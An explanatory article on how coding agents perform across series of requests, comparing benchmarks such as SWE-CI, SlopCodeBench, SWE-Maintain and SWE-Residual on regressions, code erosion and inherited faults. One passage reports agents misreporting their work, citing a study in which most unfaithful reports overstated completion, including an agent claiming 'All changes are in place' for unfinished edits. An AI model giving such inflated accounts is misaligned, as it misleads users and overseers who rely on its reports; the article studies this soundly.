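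These continuous runs carried forward the conversation as well as the code, which caused separate problems. Shastry and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro classify Sonnet 4.5's 45 failures. In the most common kind, with 20 cases, the agent solved an earlier request again. In one chain from pandas, a data-analysis library, the third request was to fix a bug in a function that flattens nested data. The agent saw test output left over from the first request, took that request to be its current task, and rewrote the earlier feature instead of fixing the bug. This kind of mistake doesn't necessarily break anything, and a fresh session might have prevented it.

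Agents did no better when they knew all the requests in advance in a test by Shastry and colleagues, who combined the requests in each chain into one document, gave it to the agent at the start, and ran the tests at the end. The five models solved 149 out of 400, slightly fewer than when the requests arrived one at a time.

### How much of the fall comes from the scoring rule?

EvoCode-Bench has two main scores. For the isolated score, SR, the agent gets one attempt at each round, starting from a correct version of all the earlier work. For the continuous score, MT@4, the agent makes four separate attempts at the whole task, and a round earns credit if at least one attempt reaches it and passes. For 12 of the 13 agents, MT@4 was 22 to 40 points lower than SR. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest MT@4, at 54.0%, and an SR of 76.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest SR, at 78.9%, but came third on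 MT@4 with 44.0%.

Some of this gap would exist even if the agents' earlier code did no harm at all, because each attempt ends at the first failure. Suppose a task has ten rounds and an agent has an 80% chance of passing each one, whatever happened before. If it attempts all ten, it passes eight on average. If it has to stop at its first failure, the pⁿ formula gives its chance of earning credit for each round, and its expected score is

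(0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹⁰) / 10 = 0.36.

The expected score falls from 80% for one round to 36% for ten, even though the agent's success rate in each round stays at 80%. For n rounds with success rate p, the expected score is p(1 − pⁿ) / (n(1 − p)). At p = 0.8, that gives 54% for five rounds and 26% for fifteen.

Taking the best of four attempts can have the opposite effect and raise the score. EvoCode-Bench tasks average about nine rounds. If Opus 4.7 had a 76.7% chance of passing each round, the formula would predict a score of 33% for a single attempt. The best of four attempts would score 69% if they failed independently, but still 33% if they always failed in the same places. The actual score of 54% is between the two. On this rough model, the scoring rule could explain between about a third and all of the gap for Opus 4.7.

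Shen and colleagues think that much of the fall in MT@4 comes from the state of the agents' own code. They point out that SR stays between 52% and 57% from round 3 to round 8, while MT@4 keeps falling. But on the same tasks MT@4 can only fall or stay level, because an agent can't pass round 5 without having passed round 4. Averaged over all agents, MT@4 was 46.7% in round 1, 36.4% in round 2, 26.9% in round 3, 22.8% in round 4 and 21.3% in round 5. Dividing each figure by the one before gives the chance that an agent that reached a round passed it, which was 78% in round 2, 74% in round 3, 85% in round 4 and 93% in round 5. This chance mostly rises, probably because the weaker agents and the harder tasks have already dropped out. So the fall in MT@4 is not evidence that agents get worse as a task goes on.

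They also took the rounds that agents had failed in the continuous runs and checked how often a single attempt starting from correct code passed. The pass rate was 57% overall, 15% in round 1 and 59% in round 7. Round 1 has no earlier code, so the 15% there must be luck. The later rise could mean that agents' earlier changes had damaged the code. But if the figures include rounds that agents never reached, which MT@4 scores as failures, stopping early would produce a similar rise.

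Shen and colleagues had a good reason to stop a run once a test failed. An agent that continues on broken code has to repair it as well as carry out the next request, and they wanted to measure only whether the agent could change working code without breaking it. The drawback is that their agents never start a round with an inherited test failure. If an agent's earlier code makes a later round harder, the cause must be a fault that the tests missed or a design that is awkward to extend.

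EvoWeb shows the effect of stopping most directly, because Nukrai and colleagues let every agent finish all ten requests and then scored the same runs in several ways. Claude Fable 5 had a mean accuracy of 90%, where each request's accuracy is the average result of its tests. Its score was 21% when they gave no credit for anything after the first request with a flaw. The models' ranking also changed, with Qwen3.8 second under this strict rule but ninth on Grade, their main measure.

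Grade is their attempt to avoid choosing a stopping rule. They imagine users who give up as soon as a request's accuracy falls below some threshold, and they average the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This works out as

Grade = (1/R) × Σ aᵣmᵣ₋₁,

where R is the number of requests, aᵣ is the accuracy of request r, and mᵣ₋₁ is the lowest accuracy of any request before it, with m₀ set to 1. Fable 5 had a Grade of 0.694, just ahead of Kimi K3 at 0.684. Early failures matter far more than late ones on this measure. An agent that half-fails the first request and gets the other nine right has a Grade of 0.50, while one that half-fails only the last request has 0.95. Both have a mean accuracy of 95%.

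According to Nukrai and colleagues, two other benchmarks for series of requests, Web-Bench and StaminaBench, also stop at the first failure. SWE-Milestone, SWE-STEPS and SWE-CI do not, so stopping can't explain the falls in the first two. SWE-CI has no isolated scores and so no fall to explain. Its main measure, EvoScore, is an average over rounds:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ,

where aᵢ is how much of the gap in passing tests between the old version and the new one the agents have closed by round i. It is negative if fewer tests pass than at the start. Chen and colleagues set γ to 1 or more, and a value above 1 gives later rounds more weight. They intend this to favour code that is easy to extend, but because the goal is fixed, an agent that makes fast early progress also carries a high aᵢ into the later rounds. Most of the gains did come in the first four.

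### Adding new behaviour and preserving old behaviour

SWE-CI has the most direct measure of regressions. Its zero-regression rate is the share of tasks in which no test that passes in one round fails in the next. In the revised paper, which covers 20 models, the rate was below 0.25 for most models and above 0.5 for only two, both from the Claude Opus series. Most models therefore broke at least one passing test in more than three-quarters of the tasks.

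Those figures may be less bad than they sound, because the agents have many chances to break something. A model that uses all 20 rounds will have a zero-regression rate of 0.25 if it has a 7% chance of causing a regression in each round. If it finishes in five rounds, the same rate implies a 24% chance in each. The programmer agent also isn't allowed to run tests, so it can't catch a regression before the round ends, as an agent normally could. And one broken test counts against the whole task, even if the agents repair it in the next round. Chen and colleagues found that for a slim majority of models, regressions became more frequent but smaller as the rounds went on.

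In SWE-Milestone, agents kept adding new behaviour but did badly at preserving the old. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had an average recall of 56% and an average precision of 38%. Deng and colleagues added up each model's recall from one milestone to the next and found that the total grew at a nearly constant rate, especially for the strongest models. The running total for precision flattened out, so later milestones contributed less and less. They fitted the running total of the Score with the curve

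y = a(1 − e^(−bx)),

which starts with slope ab and levels off at a. When each milestone started from the developers' code, the total grew in nearly a straight line.

Precision will fall over time even when an agent breaks things at a constant rate, if each unrepaired break counts again at every later milestone. Deng and colleagues followed individual tests through the Claude Code runs of Opus 4.6 and found that inherited failures and tests that could no longer run made up a growing share of the problems in later milestones. A single fault can stop many tests from running, for instance by preventing the program from compiling.

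In EvoCode-Bench, by contrast, regressions caused only a small share of failures. Shen and colleagues had a language model label the cause of each failed round, then reviewed the labels themselves. In rounds that only added features, 90% of failures came from new or existing requirements that the agent had not implemented, and 2% were regressions. Regressions rose to 11% in rounds that corrected earlier behaviour. In rounds that overturned an earlier assumption, they were 6%, and another 15% of failures came from old behaviour that the agent should have removed. Because every attempt ends at its first failure, regressions cannot accumulate as they do in SWE-Milestone.

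EvoWeb's repeated tests come closest to measuring how often individual features break. Across all 14 models, 5.2% of the tests that passed the first time did not fully pass when the browser agent ran them again after a later request. That figure may be too high, because the browser agent makes grading mistakes. When people checked 300 of its verdicts, they found that it had marked down 8 of the 212 tests they judged to have passed, or about 4%, so much of the 5.2% could be grading error. But each request repeats only one earlier test, so the repeated tests must have missed some regressions.

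Agents also made repairs that nobody had asked for. Of the earlier tests that had failed outright, 21% passed fully the second time. The breakage and repair rates happen to be close to the 5% and 20% in the earlier example of a system that settles at about 80% working, but they aren't rates per change, because several requests can come between a test and its repeat.

In EvoWeb, agents were better at preserving old features than at adding new ones or making them work with earlier ones. Nukrai and colleagues calculated a separate Grade for each type of test for eight of the models. The average was 0.58 for repeats of earlier tests, 0.55 for tests of new features and 0.51 for tests of a new feature working with an earlier one, and the order was the same for every model. Weaker models often kept a separate copy of the data on each page, so a record added on one page never appeared on another,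 even though both pages could pass their own tests. Crashes and similar runtime errors also became more common as requests accumulated, but agents seldom left an application that could not be built.

Much of the apparent disagreement between these benchmarks arises because they measure different things. EvoWeb's 5.2% is the chance that one particular feature fails a repeat test, while SWE-CI's rates depend on whether anything breaks. These numbers can be very different in a large project. Suppose a project has 6,218 old tests, as in an average SWE-Milestone milestone, and each change has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking any given test. If the tests broke independently, 46% of changes would break at least one. Real tests tend to break in groups, so fewer changes would cause a regression, but each regression would break more tests. Even so, an agent can preserve nearly all of a program's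 behaviour while breaking something in a large share of its changes.

### Are newer models better at this?

Newer models generally do better. Chen and colleagues found that within each company's models, newer ones always had a higher EvoScore, with larger gains among those released in 2026. On SWE-Milestone, Claude Opus went from 26% to 36% between versions 4.5 and 4.6 in Claude Code, and Claude Sonnet from 15% to 30%. But on the same benchmark, GPT 5.2-Codex, a version of GPT 5.2 specialised for coding, scored 13%, while GPT 5.2 scored 23%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro.

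EvoWeb has the most recent models and the highest scores of the five, but most of the difference between its scores and SWE-Milestone's must come from the benchmarks themselves rather than from improvements in the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears in both, and it scored 30% on SWE-Milestone but had a mean accuracy of 84% on EvoWeb, not far below Fable 5's 90%. EvoWeb's applications are small, the agent writes them from scratch, and each new request comes with only five tests. In SWE-Milestone, the agent takes over a large project that other people wrote, with thousands of tests of its existing behavior.

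Fable 5 still did better than the older models on EvoWeb. It failed 8% of the tests outright, compared with 15% for Sonnet 4.6 and 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Crashes and failed builds caused 2% of its failures, compared with 17% of Sonnet 4.6's. A larger share of its remaining mistakes were wrong values or styling. Nukrai and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 5, the model that reached 97% on isolated bug fixes.

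## Does the code get worse when agents build on their own designs?

The tests in those five benchmarks check how a program behaves, so they would have missed the problem in the shop after its tax change, when every test passed but the address rule was in three places. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examines the code as well. It leaves every design decision to the agent, which starts from an empty folder and then has to extend what it has built.

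The benchmark has 36 problems, each a series of 3 to 8 requests called checkpoints, for a total of 196. A request describes only what a user of the finished program could observe, such as the commands it accepts and the output it prints. It doesn't specify how to organise the code, and the agent never sees the tests. Each checkpoint begins in a fresh session, so the agent has the project folder but no record of its earlier conversation. The first version of the paper had only 20 problems and 93 checkpoints, so its figures, including a top score of 17.2%, aren't comparable with those in the revised paper.

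In one problem, an agent builds a code-search tool. The first request is to search Python files for exact text or a text pattern and print the file, line and column of each match. The second adds JavaScript and C++ files. The third adds searches by structure, where a pattern can contain placeholders, so that `print($X)` finds every call to `print` with one argument. Plain text matching can't do this reliably, so the program needs a parser, which works out the code's grammatical structure. The fourth request adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java.

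An agent that writes Python-specific code throughout its first version has to rewrite it at the second request and again at the fifth. If it had kept the language-specific code in a replaceable part, it could add a part for each new language. Both designs would get the same results on tests of the first version. By the fifth request, one solution had nearly all its decision logic in a single 117-line function, with branches for every kind of rule inside one loop.

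### Measuring erosion and verbosity

A common measure of how tangled a function is, cyclomatic complexity, counts the points where the function can take one of two paths, such as an "if" or a loop, and adds one. A function that runs straight through has a complexity of 1. Orlanski and colleagues multiply this by the square root of the function's length to get what they call its mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code).

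Structural erosion is the share of a program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose the shop's program has three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket total | 2 | 9 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Invoice | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Checkout | 13 | 36 | 13 × 6 = 78 |

The total mass is 100, and only the checkout has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 0.78.

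Erosion depends more on how complexity is distributed among functions than on the total. If the agent splits the checkout into two 18-line functions, each with six of its twelve branches, both have a complexity of 7 and erosion drops to 0, although the program makes the same decisions. The cutoff also makes erosion change abruptly in small programs. If the checkout had a complexity of 10, erosion would be 0, and one more "if" would raise it to 0.75.

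Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, show how much splitting functions can lower measured erosion. They ran four models on 35 of the problems and, after each edit, sent the agent a message naming any function it had just changed whose complexity was above 6. Average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. They then recalculated erosion as if every function with only one caller were part of that caller. For three of the models, 8% to 18% of the improvement remained. Some of the simplification was real, though, since those models' programs also had 14% to 21% fewer branches in total.

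The benchmark's other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. If a 100-line program has 30 lines that match a pattern and 20 duplicate lines, and 10 lines are in both groups, its verbosity is 0.40.

### How agents' code compares with people's

Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models with a short prompt that asked for little more than a working program. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Between the first checkpoint and the last, the average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Nearly all the growth in verbosity came from duplicated lines, whose share almost doubled, while the density of the wasteful patterns barely rose.

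Claude Opus 4.7's solution to one problem, a command-line tool for managing resources, shows how this happens. Its main function started at 38 lines with a complexity of 13 and used Python's standard module for reading command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had replaced the standard module with its own loop, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options, and it never wrote a shared function to handle them all.

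To see whether people's code does the same, the researchers sampled up to 30 commits from each of 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.34 in the human projects and 0.68 in the agents' programs, 2.0 times as high. Verbosity averaged 0.19 in the human projects and 0.44 in the agents' programs, 2.3 times as high. Only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the average agent program.

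Human and agent code differ less in whether they get worse over time. Erosion rose in 53% of the human histories that allowed the comparison, versus 77% for agents. Verbosity rose in 68% of them, versus 75.5% for agents, so it seems normal for a program to become more repetitive as it grows. Agents' code did get worse faster. Its erosion grew about five times as much per checkpoint as human code's did between sampled commits, and its verbosity grew almost seven times as much. These ratios probably exaggerate the difference, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small, new program, where a few bad functions can change the proportions a lot. The same functions would barely change them in a large project. A fairer comparison would give people the same 36 problems.

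### Asking for cleaner code

The basic prompt had no instruction to write good code, so Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts on three GPT models. One, "anti-slop", lists things to avoid, including huge functions, long chains of "if" and "else", and needless error checks. The other has instructions to plan first, write a simple solution, and then tidy it.

Both prompts produced cleaner code from the start. With the anti-slop prompt, average erosion fell from 0.64 to 0.42 for GPT-5.3 Codex, from 0.51 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4, and from 0.49 to 0.21 for GPT-5.5. The reduced averages for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are below the average for the human projects, so the high erosion in the main experiment is partly due to the instructions the agents were given.

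But the code still mostly got worse from one checkpoint to the next, with erosion rising by an average of 1.3 percentage points each time. GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt was the only combination whose code improved over a run. The lower starting point still helps, because at that average rate GPT-5.5's code would take more than 20 checkpoints to reach the level of erosion it had without the instructions, and no problem has more than eight checkpoints.

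The cleaner code was no more correct. The prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12% on average. GPT-5.5 passed 29 checkpoints in full without the anti-slop prompt and 18 with it, while GPT-5.3 Codex passed 22 in both cases.

In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, Sagenschneider (2026) found a similar effect over a much longer series of changes. Claude Opus 4.8 made 60 changes to the business rules of one web service, in two versions of the program. One version adds each rule to an existing function, while the other, built with the OfficeFloor framework, gives each rule its own function. In most comparisons, attempts to improve the structure lowered the cumulative score, even though the agent implemented each rule correctly at more than 99% of checkpoints.

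Total complexity varied by only 7% to 20% across all the versions and instructions, depending on how Sagenschneider measured it, while its location varied much more. The codebase with more concentrated complexity did better on comprehension, cost and time, which is a reason not to treat high erosion as bad in itself. This result goes against Sagenschneider's interest, since Sagenschneider is affiliated with OfficeFloor, the framework that spreads the rules out.

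*Reading the SlopCodeBench Paper*, a critique of the paper's first version, objects that the benchmark removes what a competent team would provide. The agent has no memory of why it wrote the code as it did, nobody reviews its work between checkpoints, and no one tells it which existing patterns to follow. On this view, a general request for clean code failed to stop the decline because the agent still didn't know which parts of the design were deliberate.

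SlopCodeBench measures unsupervised work from brief instructions, as the critique says, and its results may not apply to a team that plans each change carefully. However, the critique includes no measurements of such a team. The lack of conversation history may also matter less than the critique suggests, since agents can leave notes for themselves in the project folder. In SWE-STEPS, where agents kept the conversation history, their most common mistake was to solve an earlier request again.

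### Working code with the wrong structure

Erosion and verbosity scores use the same rules for every program, so they don't show whether a change suits a particular codebase's design. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead wrote a separate check for each task in *Needle in the Repo*. Their benchmark, NITR, has 21 small C++ projects, each with one or more requests, hidden tests of the program's behaviour, and a hidden check of its structure.

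In one task, a function called "add" has to work for whole numbers, then for two kinds of decimal number, and finally for very large whole numbers. Of the 23 setups tested, 17 wrote a separate copy of the function for each type of number. The structural check required a template, a single definition that works for any type. Both solutions pass every behavioural test, but without a template, the program needs another copy of the function for each new type.

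Across all tasks, 64 of 483 outcomes passed the behaviour tests but failed the structural check. Another 175 passed both, so about 27% of the solutions that worked had the wrong structure. That share is uncertain, because a task-by-task table in the same paper lists only 32 such outcomes, not 64.

The checks also reflect the researchers' own judgement, and some are debatable. Many reviewers would accept four one-line copies of an addition function because they add little burden. Another task is arguably a better test of design. It asks the agent to separate two parts of a program, and 15 setups left one part doing checks that belonged in the other. Zhu and colleagues ran each setup only once per task, and the agents could read the project but not compile or run it.

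The setups passed 53.5% of the tasks with a single change but only 20.6% of those with several. The pⁿ formula predicts a similar drop even if early design mistakes don't make later steps harder. If a task had three steps, each as likely to succeed as a single change, about 15% of attempts would pass (0.535³).

Software maintainers also reject code that passes its tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed agents' patches as if deciding whether to accept them. Their approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated test score, even after METR adjusted for how often maintainers reject human patches. Maintainers could reject a patch for poor code quality or for faults in how it worked, so the gap reflects more than structure.

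### Why have the scores barely moved?

SlopCodeBench also tests whether the code behaves correctly, and the best models have improved little on that measure. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest cumulative score, 14.8%, and no model had passed every checkpoint of any problem. In November, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, at 16.3%. The leaderboard did not yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

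The isolated score in the table below is the share of checkpoints where the code passes the tests new to that checkpoint, although the agent still starts from its own earlier code. The core score counts only tests of behaviour stated or shown in the request.

| Model | Effort setting | Cumulative | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 9.2% | 17.3% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
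| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 65.8% | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
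| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.5 by three checkpoints out of 196. Changing the effort setting can move a score by as much. Opus 5.5 passed 28 checkpoints at medium effort but only 25 at extra high. Rescoring also has a small effect: in June, Snorkel AI listed GPT-5.5 with one checkpoint fewer than it has now. The best cumulative score may therefore not have risen since the spring, though it is clearly higher than Opus 4.5's.

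The newest models write less repetitive code, and GPT-6 Astra's verbosity at extra-high effort is below the human average of 0.19. Erosion shows no similar decline. It depends heavily on effort, and at medium effort the newest models' code is about as eroded as Opus 4.5's.

The 97% on SWE-bench Verified came alongside sharp rises on other coding benchmarks in the same period. Snorkel AI (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 solved 62.1% of the tasks in its Senior SWE-Bench, a 40% improvement on Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored about 30% on the hardest part of Frontier Code, up from around 10% for the previous Opus model. Anthropic sells both models, but the result is relevant because the software company Cognition built Frontier Code to mark down code that passes its tests but wouldn't last in a real codebase.

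GPT-6 Astra's best run gives some idea of why SlopCodeBench has been different. It passed every test at 32 of the 196 checkpoints. At another 30, it passed all the new tests but failed at least one from an earlier checkpoint. At 74, it passed the core tests but failed at least one other test of the new request. At the remaining 60, it failed a core test.

Cumulative scoring accounts for the 30 failures in the second group and roughly halves the score. These failures aren't necessarily regressions. Some may be inherited test failures, which agents can easily miss because the tests are hidden. But cumulative scoring can't be the main reason for the lack of progress, because the best isolated score has also risen only from 28% to 32%.

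The agents' earlier designs also can't explain most of the failures. At the first checkpoint, before the agents had any earlier code to build on, the core score averaged 64.6% across models. That was 2.5 times the isolated score, which was therefore about 26%. By the last checkpoint, the isolated score had fallen to about 7%. Poor designs may have contributed to this fall, but the later requests may also be harder. SWE-Milestone could separate the two effects by starting agents from correct code, but SlopCodeBench has no such comparison.

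The 74 failures in the largest group involve tests of behavior that the request doesn't specify. The first code-search request, for example, lists three options that a text pattern may use and forbids any others, but doesn't say what the program should do if someone uses a forbidden one. A careful programmer would handle that case, but could not know which of several sensible responses a hidden test would expect. Failing such a test therefore shows a real weakness only when the agent missed the case altogether, not when it guessed the wrong response.

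Benchmarks that people have checked by hand can still contain many unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, and 35.5% had tests that rejected correct solutions because they didn't match one particular implementation. Orlanski and colleagues revised unclear tests and checked that each problem was solvable in principle. They also removed problems that leading agents could solve in one attempt, which would have kept the scores low at the start.

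The best evidence of a real weakness is the 60 checkpoints where GPT-6 Astra failed a core test. Models have been getting better at the core tests. Opus 4.5 failed them at 83 checkpoints, and Opus 5.5 at medium effort failed them at 51. This progress does little to raise the cumulative score, because failing any test fails the whole checkpoint. In the experiment by Chapados and colleagues, agents given only a general reminder about code quality passed 67% to 78% of the hidden tests at the final checkpoint, depending on the model. A model could raise that share considerably and still fail nearly every checkpoint.

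The choice of problems also makes a large difference. Dex Horthy, who runs the developer-tools company HumanLayer, reran six of them, with 30 checkpoints in total. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed 10 checkpoints in full, while two runs of Kimi K3 passed 8 and 7. Sol's 33% pass rate is more than twice its score on the full benchmark. Tabbit's *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a second-hand summary of Horthy's post, names the six problems, and Snorkel AI rates four of them as easy in its catalogue.

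Horthy stresses that the sample is small and the result isn't statistically conclusive. HumanLayer also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells tools that help teams keep control of code written by agents. According to Tabbit, Horthy ran each model only once per provider and thought the rules for wasteful code might be too aggressive, since about 95% of the lines in Sol's final programs broke at least one.

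Two of the leaderboard's columns are similarly inconsistent. It lists 89% of Sol's lines as matching a wasteful pattern but gives Sol a verbosity of 0.38. Verbosity includes those lines, so it should not be lower. Snorkel AI now describes 341 patterns, up from 137 in the paper, so the two columns probably use different sets. The verbosity figures for the older models match the paper's, so verbosity is the safer column to compare.

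The benchmark's most important omission is a human solve rate. Orlanski and colleagues compared agents with people on code quality, but not on whether they could pass the checkpoints. METR's study shows how a human baseline changes the interpretation of an agent's score. When maintainers reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%. METR therefore treats 68% as the standard, so an agent with 34% approval gets an adjusted score of 50%. On SlopCodeBench, GPT-6 Astra's 16.3% would be less than a fifth of the human score if skilled programmers passed 90% of the checkpoints under the same rules, but about two-fifths if they passed 40%.

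## Why do later changes fail?

Agents in SlopCodeBench did much worse on later requests, but we can't tell from the results whether their earlier code was the cause. As in the invented shop, a change might fail because the system already behaves incorrectly, because the existing code works but is hard to build on, or because the agent has lost track of an earlier requirement.

The strongest evidence is that later changes fail because of broken behaviour, which agents seldom repair and which also interferes with their next task. Experiments have had mixed results on whether agents' working code is harder to build on than people's. Requirements clearly do get lost, but the main experiment on this is too small and too hard to interpret to show how much it matters.

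### The same request from two starting points

Researchers can separate the effect of a request's difficulty from the effect of the code's state by giving an agent the same request on two versions of the code. Pan and colleagues did this with SWE-Maintain, the benchmark that the python_unidiff case comes from. It has 100 series of three changes each, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. For the second and third changes in each series, the agent starts once from the developers' code and once from the code it produced. The request, model, harness, limits and hidden tests are the same both times, and each change begins in a fresh session.

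The researchers also made sure that all the earlier tests could keep passing. They replayed the developers' own changes in order and included a series only if the tests from every earlier change still passed, except where the developers had deliberately changed the behaviour being tested.

Across 1,996 pairs of runs, covering five systems and two models, agents completed the new request 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). The completion rate was lower in all ten combinations of system and model. At the first change, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the later losses of 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third.

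The gap was larger, at 14.0 points, when the tests from all earlier changes also had to pass. Part of this larger gap comes from how the researchers define success, because an agent whose starting code already fails an earlier test must fix that fault too.

In 68% of the pairs, the agent's own starting code already failed a test from an earlier change. In the table, success means passing the new tests and all the earlier ones.

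| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code | Difference (points) | Difference on the new request alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes, and the new request is not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

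Agents that started from broken code almost never ended with everything working, and they also completed the new request less often. Agents whose code passed the earlier tests had no detectable disadvantage. The last row excludes cases where the agent's earlier change had already done what the new request asked, and a few that the researchers couldn't check. The difference in that row is +2.7 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1. Pan and colleagues conclude that the disadvantage of building on agents' code comes mainly from inherited test failures.

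Many of these failures were not regressions, because the earlier change had never worked. Averaged over the ten combinations, the agents' first change passed its own tests 43% of the time, so about 57% of second changes started from broken code. The totals imply that about 78% of third changes did too. In 28% of the broken cases, the agent had made no valid change. In another 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. A further 26% involved missing names or functions that expected different inputs, which could partly reflect tests that assume the developers' naming. Even when the only inherited failures were wrong results, agents completed 4.4 percentage points fewer new requests.

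The 68% would probably be lower in ordinary use. The agents never saw the tests from earlier changes, whereas a real project usually keeps the tests for a finished feature, and the next agent can run them. A stronger model would also complete more of the first requests. The experiment used GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and ran each once from each starting point. The changes were small (the developers' versions typically touched 17 lines in one file), so the experiment shows little about what happens after dozens of changes or one large redesign.

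### Why agents leave inherited faults alone

An agent can't run a hidden test, but it can compare existing code with what the user asked for. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested whether agents do this when they take over work that looks finished. Three inexpensive models first attempted tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, and Terminal-Bench, where an agent operates a whole computer through its command line. The researchers kept 198 attempts that the first agent had submitted as complete but that failed the hidden tests. A second agent then received the original request and the leftover work, with no sign that the first attempt had failed.

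Agents sometimes report unfinished work as finished. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69% of the unfaithful claims overstated what the agent had achieved. The largest group of these, 110 claims, overstated how complete the work was. In one case, a user wanted a dropdown list for choosing a domain. The agent updated one form and reported, "All changes are in place", but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still had text boxes.

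All five agents that Li and colleagues tested did much worse when they continued from leftover work than when they started the same tasks from scratch. On DeepSWE, GLM-5.3-Flash had the largest drop, from 69% to 15%, and Qwen-3.8-Flash had the smallest, at 21 points. GPT-6-Sol fell from 66% to 34%. On Terminal-Bench, the drops were between 21 and 35 points. Most of the leftover work on DeepSWE was nearly right. The median attempt passed 98.4% of the tests, though some of those tests would have passed before anyone did any work.

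The researchers call the main problem acceptance bias, meaning that the agent infers the task from the existing work instead of checking that work against the request. In 59% to 88% of the failed DeepSWE runs, depending on the model, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. Yet the same agents passed 73% to 88% of those tests when they did the task from scratch. None of the agents discarded the inherited changes and started over, although they all looked at the changes and were free to do so.

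The clearest sign of acceptance bias was in files that the correct solution changes but the first agent had left alone. Agents changed at least one such file in 40% to 48% of runs when they started from scratch, but in only 7% to 15% when they started from the first agent's work. They often opened these files without editing them. In one task, Gemini-3.8-Flash was asked for an encryption package. It reviewed the existing version, ran its tests, saw them pass, and submitted the package after 43 steps without editing a file. The package failed eleven hidden tests, all of which the same model had passed when it wrote the package itself.

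In 11 of 30 failed runs that the researchers sampled, GPT-6-Sol identified the fault in the earlier work and tried to fix it. Three of the other models did so in at most 2 of 30. GPT-6-Sol still scored 32 points lower when it built on leftover work than when it started from scratch.

These agents could see the original request. In a series of changes, the next request is usually about something else, so an agent has even less reason to check whether the previous one was completed. This may help explain why so few of the agents in SWE-Maintain ended with every test passing. The tendency described earlier, for models to make more errors after their own errors, might also contribute, although here the errors were another model's. But these drops may be larger than those in everyday use, because a person who repeats a request usually says what was wrong with the first attempt.

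### Can working code still cause failures?

Pan and colleagues describe a case in which an agent's code passed its tests and still caused trouble later. The project, parse_crontab, works out when a scheduled job should next run. The first request was to make it work under Python 3, which had dropped several features of Python 2, including a counting function called `xrange`. The developers defined a replacement once, at the top of the file, along with a list of the number types that the program accepts, so that any code in the file could use both. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, instead rewrote only the lines that the request's tests would run.

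Both solutions passed the tests for that change and for the next one. The third request was to accept Sunday as the end of a range of weekdays. By then, the file contained new code that used `xrange` and the list of number types. In the developers' version, this code worked and the agent completed the request. In the agent's version, neither was defined, and 8 of 10 tests failed because of errors in code unrelated to Sundays.

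The agent's first solution was too narrow, but the experiment's set-up also contributed to the failure. The code that crashed came from the project's own later history, and its developers could rely on the definitions at the top of the file. Anyone extending the agent's version would have quickly found those definitions missing. It is also unclear how the crashing code reached the agent's version, since the researchers' stated method leaves out the developers' commits between the selected changes.

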